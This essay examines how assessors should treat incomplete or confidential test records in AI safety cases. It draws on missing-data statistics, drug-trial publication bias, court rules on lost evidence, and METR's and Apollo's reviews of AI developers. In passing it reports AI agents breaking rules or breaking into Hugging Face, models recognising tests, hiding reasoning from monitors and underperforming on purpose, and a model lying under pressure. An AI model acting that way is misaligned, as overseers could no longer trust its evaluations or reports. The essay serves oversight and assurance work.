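Combining several pieces of evidence is harder still. Suppose two sets of tests support the same claim, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, both will mislead 1% of the time. If the only doubt about either is whether their shared scorer works, both will mislead 10% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* uses different calculations for different degrees of independence. To choose between them, assessors have to know how independent the tests were, and when logs are missing they may not even know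 which scorer graded which test.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. A summary of their approach, *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, applies probabilities only to arguments already judged logically sound, mainly for less critical systems and for judging residual doubts. A high probability therefore can't make up for an unsound argument, which removes one of the main dangers of scoring.

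Whether the numbers are worth producing is less clear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. According to the paper, the method should help with comparisons even if the absolute probabilities mean little, but the paper left open whether the numbers justify the effort. It also cited a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. For a damaged test record, comparisons may be enough, because the developer mainly needs to know which gap to repair first.

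### Nimrod and the acceptance of known doubts

A more serious objection to weighing gaps is that people who want approval can find a reason to tolerate each one. Before the RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, the Ministry of Defence had accepted the Nimrod safety case with many known hazards still unresolved. Hawkins and colleagues separate safety from confidence because of problems they saw in sprawling safety cases, and they note that the official review of the loss highlighted many of the same problems.

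Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork exercises among the known weaknesses of safety cases. To counter them, he recommends that safety case authors look for ways the system may be unsafe. Assessors need the same habit, especially when they have more discretion over each gap. The strict view wastes sound evidence, but it makes it harder to argue that a gap doesn't matter.

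Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that its rules make this kind of acceptance visible. An unresolved defeater appears in the argument beside the claim it threatens, and the case is incomplete until somebody resolves the defeater or assesses and accepts the risk. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) similarly says a case should report deficiencies in its evidence. The DeepMind review gives the reply some support, since the reviewers could object to the lack of risk assessments for ten defeaters partly because DeepMind had published those defeaters.

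But DeepMind's ten defeaters were visible, and that didn't lead to a risk assessment. Written defeaters help only if somebody with the power to stop the project reads and understands them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that time pressure and AI-generated documents make this less likely, since a safety case can now look coherent without anyone having understood it. It proposes that the decision-maker write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. It also devises tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

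For the 600-run agent, a proper entry would record that nobody can verify the 200 results in the summary table, what damage a hidden violation could do, who accepts that risk, and what happens to the claim without the unverified runs. A manager who approved the agent on the 1% claim would be signing a document that showed the usable evidence was 59 runs short of what the claim needs.

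## Whether a missing record is itself a warning sign

Anyone who says that the developer of the 600-run agent is 59 runs short assumes that the 240 surviving transcripts are a fair sample of the runs that took place. If the other transcripts disappeared for reasons unrelated to the results, such as the closure of a storage account, the sample is fair, only smaller. But if transcripts showing violations were more likely to disappear, the remaining ones make the agent look better than it is, and the upper bound of 1.24% is too low.

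How much too low depends on how selective the loss was. Let q be the bound calculated from the surviving transcripts, and let ρ be the chance that a run with a violation keeps its transcript, divided by the same chance for a clean run. The corrected bound is:

p = q / [q + ρ(1 − q)]

If violations were half as likely as clean runs to stay on file (ρ = 0.5), the bound would rise from 1.24% to about 2.5%. If they were a fifth as likely, it would be about 5.9%.

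This is why people who disagree about how to treat a gap often disagree first about what caused it. Under the strict view, an assessor excludes the 360 unusable runs but takes the 240 at face value, which isn't strict enough if someone removed the bad runs. Repeating 59 tests repairs the record if the loss was innocent, but if it was selective, the developer should start again with 299. An assessor who calculates a tipping point still has to judge whether that many hidden violations are plausible, and so does one who weighs the gap within the whole argument.

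### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of loss depends on, using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. If a disk fails and every record was equally likely to be stored on it, the data are missing completely at random. If the chance of loss depends only on information still on file, the data are missing at random. If it still depends on the missing contents after the assessor accounts for everything on file, the data are missing not at random.

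In symbols, let R be the pattern of which records survive, Y_obs the data on file and Y_mis the missing data. The data are missing at random if:

P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs)

Data can be "missing at random" even when somebody chose what to delete, so the name is misleading. Suppose the developer deleted long transcripts first to save storage, and an index still lists the length of every run. Of the 440 runs on the released agent, 220 were short and 220 long, and transcripts survive for 200 short runs and 40 long ones. The assessor can calculate separate bounds of about 1.5% for short runs and 7.2% for long ones. Pooling the groups gives 1.24%, which is too optimistic if agents break rules more often on long tasks. Without the index, the assessor couldn't make this correction.

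The surviving records can't show whether the missing ones were lost accidentally or deleted deliberately. One developer might lose 200 clean runs in a server failure, and another might delete 200 runs because ten of them contained violations. If both were left with 240 clean transcripts, an assessor couldn't tell the two cases apart by reading them.

### How a lost record changes the odds

A hypothetical example shows how much a lost record can reveal. A developer runs 1,000 batches of tests, 10% of which contain a failure. It loses the records of half the batches with a failure and a tenth of the batches without one.

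| | With a failure | Clean | Total | Share with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record lost | 50 | 90 | 140 | 36% |
| Record survives | 50 | 810 | 860 | 6% |
| All batches | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

An assessor who picks a batch at random and finds its record missing should raise the estimated chance that it contained a failure from 10% to about 36%. The surviving records are also misleading, because they show a failure rate of 6%. If the developer had lost the same share of records for batches with and without failures, the chance would be 10% whether or not the record was missing.

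How much a missing record raises the odds of a failure depends on the ratio between the two loss rates. Here the ratio is five to one, so the odds go from 1:9 to 5:9. If a developer loses half of all its records regardless of their contents, a missing record does not change the odds, however careless the developer looks. A developer that loses only 10% of its failures and 0.5% of its clean batches keeps far more of its records, but the ratio is 20, so with the same starting odds a missing record has about a 69% chance of having contained a failure.

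In practice an assessor rarely knows either rate. To measure them, somebody needs a second, complete copy of the results, and medicine has one.

### What antidepressant makers published

In *Prying Open the File Drawer*, Sparks (2009) credits Robert Rosenthal with coining the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. In Rosenthal's worst case, the journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in file drawers.

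Outsiders can see some unpublished drug trial results, because a company that wants approval in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions published in journals. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive. The published results also made the drugs look about 32% more effective overall than the full set did.

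In these figures, the real loss ratio is about 23, since 22 of the 36 trials that the FDA had not judged positive went unpublished, compared with 1 of the 38 positive trials. Before checking the journals, a doctor would have put the chance that any one trial was not judged positive at about 49%. After learning that the trial was unpublished, the doctor should have raised that to 96%.

According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 41% of antidepressant trials without positive results appeared only in articles that pooled several trials, whereas 96% of positive trials had an article of their own. When a trial appeared only in pooled articles, readers could find its individual result on the original question just 22% of the time. Similarly, the results of the 200 agent runs survive only in the summary table, although nobody knows whether the developer summarised them to hide negative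 results.

The bias has since shrunk. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in print as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven appeared as negative, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a pooled analysis, where the company got a favourable result by handling dropouts differently. By their count, the share of negative trials that companies reported openly rose from 11% to 47%.

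AI assessors shouldn't apply the ratio of 23 to AI tests. Both studies were about whether drugs worked, and journal editors as well as companies influenced what was published. An AI developer alone decides which of its tests to publish, which might make selective publication easier, but no regulator holds a full set of the developer's results that could be used to measure it.

### When courts assume the worst

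In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith never produced them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality. Lawyers call this kind of assumption an adverse inference.

American federal courts are cautious about inferring that a lost electronic record was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies only if the party had a duty to preserve the information, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. The duty generally begins once the party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures needed to cure the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The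 judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell jurors that they may or must presume it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

The committee behind the amendment reasoned that information lost through negligence might have favoured either side. A careless party loses favourable and unfavourable records at about the same rate, so the loss reveals little about what they contained. Deliberate destruction reveals more, because a party that destroys evidence on purpose usually knows what is in it.

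Automatic deletion can count as intentional. Google let employees decide which internal chats to save, and the rest disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge in Epic Games' antitrust case against Google found that the company had meant to keep chats out of the litigation, and he told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google. An AI developer's storage could work the same way if it erases transcripts after a week unless a tester saves them.

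Under this test, a court would seldom draw an adverse inference from the absence of old AI transcripts. The European duty to keep test logs for high-risk systems doesn't begin until December 2027, and California's SB 53 contains no general duty to keep them. Even a regulation that requires a company to keep a record doesn't automatically create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit. But a developer that cites 600 runs in a safety case knows that an assessor may ask to see them. It seems reasonable to say that a duty to keep the records starts then, and to be more suspicious of later deletions.

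An assessor also has less need to prove intent than a court does. Courts require that proof partly because an adverse inference can decide a case against someone who was only careless. The assessor only has to judge whether the surviving records are a fair sample. The antidepressant literature, for example, was badly skewed, although Turner, Matthews and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies, journal editors or both were responsible.

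### The tests behind Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of models. There was no system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, published eight days after the release, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. xAI didn't answer questions about whether a system card existed. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, asked publicly which tests the company had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

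A year earlier, at a summit in Seoul, xAI had committed to being open about its risk assessments and their outcomes, so its silence is somewhat more informative than silence from a company that had never agreed to publish anything. But Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards, so a late report is weak evidence of bad results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, six weeks after the release. With xAI's safeguards on, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful questions it should have refused, though it complied with 14% of the malicious requests in a test of agents. It lied on 43% of the questions in a test that puts models under pressure to lie. On a virology test where human experts score 22.1%, it scored 60% through xAI's programming interface and 71% in the consumer version. xAI said it had added filters against biological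 and chemical weapons because of the model's abilities in those fields.

xAI published these bad results, which is evidence that it was not determined to hide them. But the card gives no test dates and identifies no checkpoints, and its results are for the versions available to customers in August. If xAI already had the virology scores in July, the public went six weeks without learning of the risk that the company ranks highest. If it ran those tests later, Hendrycks was referring either to earlier runs or to different tests, whose results may still be unpublished.

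xAI's later *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) avoided this ambiguity by stating in a single sentence that the company evaluated the model's safety-relevant behaviour before release. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a dated list of changes, which names four tests whose results xAI corrected five days after the card first appeared.

An outsider's results can help where a developer's record is thin. Microsoft ran its own safety tests on Grok 4 and found the model less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. This doesn't show that xAI withheld anything, because the two companies may have used different tests and given the model different instructions.

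### Grading companies on what they publish

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on how well they could contain a model that tried to escape human control. It used only public material to assess six practices, including how companies log and monitor their systems' internal activity, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

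According to Inc. Russia, Google objected that the report didn't reflect all its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing risk framework. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting, pausing or shutting down a model and had already used it. Assodigitale notes that the grades don't prove that a company without public documents lacks internal measures.

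The companies are right about the logic. OpenAI's grade improved partly because, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company described its response in more detail. A company with better controls and no such incident would have had less to describe. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, gave another innocent reason for silence: a company that breaks very specific public promises can be sued for false advertising.

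Silence is therefore common whether or not a company has good practices. If nine in ten companies with good logging and all companies with poor logging would publish nothing about it, silence multiplies the odds of poor logging by only about 1.1. Refusing to answer an assessor in private would be stronger evidence of poor logging, because a private answer carries little risk from competitors or false-advertising claims.

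Missing answers can also make a company look less safe than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company an overall grade above C+. The index relies largely on public material and a survey, and four companies didn't respond, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies with poor practices may have been less willing to answer, but not answering may also have lowered their grades, because a company gets no credit for safety work it doesn't disclose.

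### How to tell innocent loss from selective loss

The best protection is a register, held outside the company, that lists tests before they begin. The FDA's files are a good check on the journals because the agency receives each study's plan in advance, so a company can't hide that the study exists or later change what it was meant to measure. Public registers have worked less well. The American one opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it until medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require registration, after which the registration rate rose 73% in five months. By the time of the 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues, the government had failed to collect over $5 billion in fines for unreported results, and many journals were still publishing unregistered trials. A register of AI tests would probably need similar pressure, which an assessor can supply by refusing to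 count favourable runs that the developer didn't register, although many useful tests are unplanned and will never be registered.

Computing bills can reveal tests that are missing from every register. If an agent breaks its rules in 2% of runs, a developer who tests it in batches of 50 and keeps only the perfect batches needs about 1,650 runs to collect 600. At about 50,000 tokens per run (the units of text that AI providers charge for), 600 runs should use 30 million tokens, and 1,650 should use about 82 million. The difference is too large to miss, though crashed runs and debugging could explain some of it. Bills are much worse at exposing small deletions. If the cost of a run is uncertain by 10%, nobody could tell from the total whether the developer had discarded 40 runs out of 640.

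If the test harness numbers every run in order and the developer can't reset the counter, each deleted run leaves a gap. Random run identifiers are useless for this because deleting a run leaves no gap. A storage failure tends to remove everything from a certain date or machine. If 12 complete batches survive from a sequence of 33, and the missing ones are scattered among them, somebody probably chose which to keep. The assessor can also compare the missing runs with the surviving ones on anything the index still records, such as length, cost or task. If the missing runs were mostly attempts at the hardest tasks, the surviving runs aren't a fair sample, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

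Interviews can establish the order of events, which is often the most useful fact. If the transcripts disappeared before anyone had scored or read them, nobody could have chosen them for their results. The assessor should talk to the testers separately, ask when they last saw the files and who could delete them, and check their answers against the storage provider's log, because people forget. Some testers will be reluctant to speak against their employer, so it helps if the company lets them share confidential information, as Anthropic has agreed to do with METR. If two engineers independently describe a storage account that closed before the scoring began, and the provider confirms the date, the assessor can treat the 240 surviving transcripts as a smaller but fair sample. If one of them remembers a request to clear out the bad batches, the assessor should set aside all 240 and ask for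 299 new runs.

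## Whether evidence that cannot be shown to others should count

A test record can be complete even if most of the people who rely on it cannot see it. Suppose the 240 surviving transcripts show the contents of a customer's private files. The developer could let an assessor read the transcripts in confidence, give the assessor only an attestation (a formal statement that the transcripts contain no violations), or show outsiders nothing. A reader of the final report can conclude different things in each case, even though the evidence is the same.

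| What outsiders get | What the reader can conclude | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor reads the transcripts but can't publish them | Someone who didn't write the safety case has checked the evidence | The assessor's skill and independence, and that the company let the assessor report any problem |
| The assessor receives only an attestation | The company formally stands behind the claim and may have to answer for it if it is false | That the person who signed was honest and had checked |
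| Nobody outside the company sees anything | The company makes the claim | The company |

An assessor who had read the transcripts could report an upper bound of 1.24% on the violation rate, and a reader who trusted the assessor could use it. If there were only an attestation, the figure would come from the company itself.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports drew on evidence that METR couldn't publish in full. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the full text, but the public versions leave some passages out.

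METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, along with a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in the information outweighed the company's, and whether any removed passage mattered to a disagreement between them. It found the redactions justified. The most important ones concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model. METR recommended summarizing them, and the public report now states that METR saw an estimate of the increase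 in training computation. METR couldn't verify the estimate.

METR agreed that the risk was low but did not accept all of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model might learn to misbehave, and to recognise tests, without needing to write out any reasoning that a monitor could catch.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages from the report and marked each with a footnote. METR thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have stayed in. Anthropic had labeled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of them covered commercially sensitive material that wasn't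 intellectual property.

Much of the evidence was never in the report. METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points and dropped three of its objections because of the private answers it received. For two of these, METR told readers what it had learned, such as that the model had scored poorly on a test for which the report gave no score. For the third, it wrote only that Anthropic had explained why the model now refused safety research less often. Readers can weigh the first two answers themselves but have to rely on METR's judgment for the third.

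Another private answer made METR less confident. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered faults.

METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence on abilities was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought in the end that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought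 the follow-up might have pressured them. It also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, so a reader can follow most of the argument from public material. This makes the review more useful than if METR had only said that it had seen everything and was satisfied.

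Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 review. Such a power doesn't necessarily make a favourable review less believable, because the company would have allowed that review anyway, but the reviewer might soften its criticism to avoid a veto. The power does more harm when readers judge a set of reviews together, since ten favourable reviews are weaker evidence if the company blocked five others. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared.

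METR ran another pilot with several companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the arrangement as an improvement on earlier ones that required METR to submit some of its reports to companies for approval. But participants could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

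### When the evidence is an attestation

For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous abilities and so make tests of them misleading. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose. METR published the questions but not the answers, so the public mostly doesn't know what Anthropic said.

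METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one in four relevant employees would have known that an answer was false, and METR picked employees at random, it would miss the problem 75% of the time with one interview and about 24% of the time with five.

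Anthropic had to correct at least one answer. It first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

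Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic was dishonest. It seems to have answered before looking closely enough, and an assessor who accepted the answer without checking would have relied on a mistake. An attestation should therefore state what the signatory examined and when. For the 200 runs in the summary table, "There were no violations" is nearly worthless. "I read all 200 transcripts on 3 March, before the storage account closed, and found no violations" is better, because the assessor can interview the signatory and check whether the account's access log records that visit. That statement alone still wouldn't satisfy the American pipeline regulator.

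### What reviewers at OpenAI may disclose

OpenAI has usually kept some control over what its outside testers publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that results from pre-release testing needed its approval and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

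Two arrangements later in 2026 gave reviewers more access, on very different terms for disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and that the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work essential to the deal. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's fuller statement of the terms.

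| Term | METR and Redwood | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Two researchers for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Public report | A broad summary; only OpenAI received the full 61 pages | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess |
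| Redactions | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing redactions | The reviewers couldn't do this independently | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

A reader of the METR and Redwood summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or something important. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the reviewers accepted this for a pilot they didn't intend to be fully transparent to the public, and that they expected future evaluations to be more open. METR got better terms for its separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Its report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens by stating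 that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it, so readers can tell how much the missing text matters without seeing it.

Apollo's terms also cover what employees say. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company discarded a batch of tests. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers then know not to rely on conclusions that needed the attestation, but they do not learn what the engineer said. A refusal is only weak evidence of bad news, since lawyers may refuse to confirm something true.

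These rights don't help with anything Apollo never hears about. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, though it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final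 say over so much of it.

OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The terms also vary between assessors. Transluce, another of the four, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi.

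The critics are right that this is far less than the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. But Apollo's disclosure terms are an improvement for readers, because if limits on access prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion, it can say so and explain why.

### Secrecy and reproducibility

Some test evidence should stay secret. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the correct answers. A full description of the weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it, possibly including the company's own AI agents. Trade secrets are a weaker reason, but METR accepted that the details Anthropic removed in 2025 would plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. Confidentiality can also let outsiders see more, because AI companies worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals and would probably show less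 to an assessor they expected to publish everything.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026) that this secrecy should reduce what a developer is allowed to claim. They point to an "evidential inversion", in which the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A paper about an ordinary image-recognition benchmark usually comes with the code, the model and the test images, while a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may come with a few paragraphs of prose. They found that third parties couldn't reproduce the safety claims even for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outsiders.

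One proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort the safety claims in its papers into three tiers. The people proposing this don't want developers to publish dangerous material.

| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone; there is enough material to repeat the test | Full ordinary support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified support |
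| Restricted | Nobody outside, because even confidential review isn't feasible | Context only; it can't show that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

In the 600-run example, the 240 transcripts would be in the controlled tier if an approved auditor could read them. The 200 runs in the summary table would be in the restricted tier at best, so the developer could mention them but not use them to support the 1% claim. The strict view treats those 200 runs much the same way, but it would let an assessor give full weight to the 240 transcripts after reading them. This proposal would still qualify the claim because other researchers can't repeat the test.

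The proposal would apply only to papers submitted to one conference, so a company could avoid it by putting the same claim in a system card. The controlled tier still depends on trust, although readers would be trusting a panel instead of the developer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues are still right that secrecy should put a developer at a disadvantage. Developers can cite security to protect dangerous details or to hide embarrassing results. If a secret test supported a claim as strongly as an open one, they would have little reason to give assessors access. METR's reviews suggest that controlled access can work for much of this evidence, because METR could explain most of its disagreements without revealing what it had seen in confidence.

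### Committing to test logs without publishing them

A developer can prove that it hasn't changed a set of confidential logs since a given date by using a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

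For the 600 runs, it would work like this:

1. The developer adds a long random number to each log and computes the hash of the two together. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short log, such as "run 12: pass", and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. The developer joins the 600 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. This takes ten rounds.
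3. The developer sends the root and the number of logs to the assessor, or publishes them. The root reveals nothing about what is in the logs.
4. The assessor picks some runs at random. For each one, the developer hands over the log, its random number and the hashes that were paired with it in each round, of which there are at most ten.
5. The assessor recomputes the root from these. If it matches, the log is exactly the one that the developer had when it sent the root.

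The order of the steps matters because the developer has to finalize all 600 logs before it knows which ones the assessor will ask for. Suppose six of them show violations that the developer left out of its summary. An assessor who picks 60 logs at random has about a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six. With 240, the chance is about 95%. The 240 surviving transcripts don't provide the same assurance, because the assessor didn't choose them.

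The method also lets the public check the evidence later. A developer could publish the root now and the logs in five years, when the trade secrets in them are out of date, and anyone could then confirm that the logs match the root.

But if the storage account closes, the assessor can't recover a lost log from its hash and can only see that the developer has failed to produce it. A matching hash also doesn't show that the logged scores were right.

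A valid root also doesn't show that the developer ran no other tests. A developer who kept only the 600 runs from clean batches could commit to those 600 and pass every check, so the assessor would still need a test plan registered in advance or computing bills to look for omitted runs.

Special hardware can prove that a particular model took a particular test. Some processors contain a secret signing key installed by the manufacturer. Such a processor computes the hashes of the model and the test harness as it loads them, runs the test in protected memory, and signs a statement of the hashes and the result. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, although it comes from a chip rather than a company official. The assessor can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate without seeing the model, and can encrypt the test questions so that the developer never sees them.

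If the 200 runs in the summary table had taken place on such hardware, the assessor could be fairly sure that this model and this scorer had produced the zero. The assessor would still need evidence that customers are using a model with the same hash. The developer could also have run the test fifty times and handed over only the best result, unless the assessor issued a fresh code for each permitted run. The proof also depends on the chip's security, and researchers have extracted signing keys from several such processors. If the 200 tasks never gave the agent a reason to exceed its permissions, the signed zero would be genuine but would be almost no evidence of how the agent behaves when it has one.
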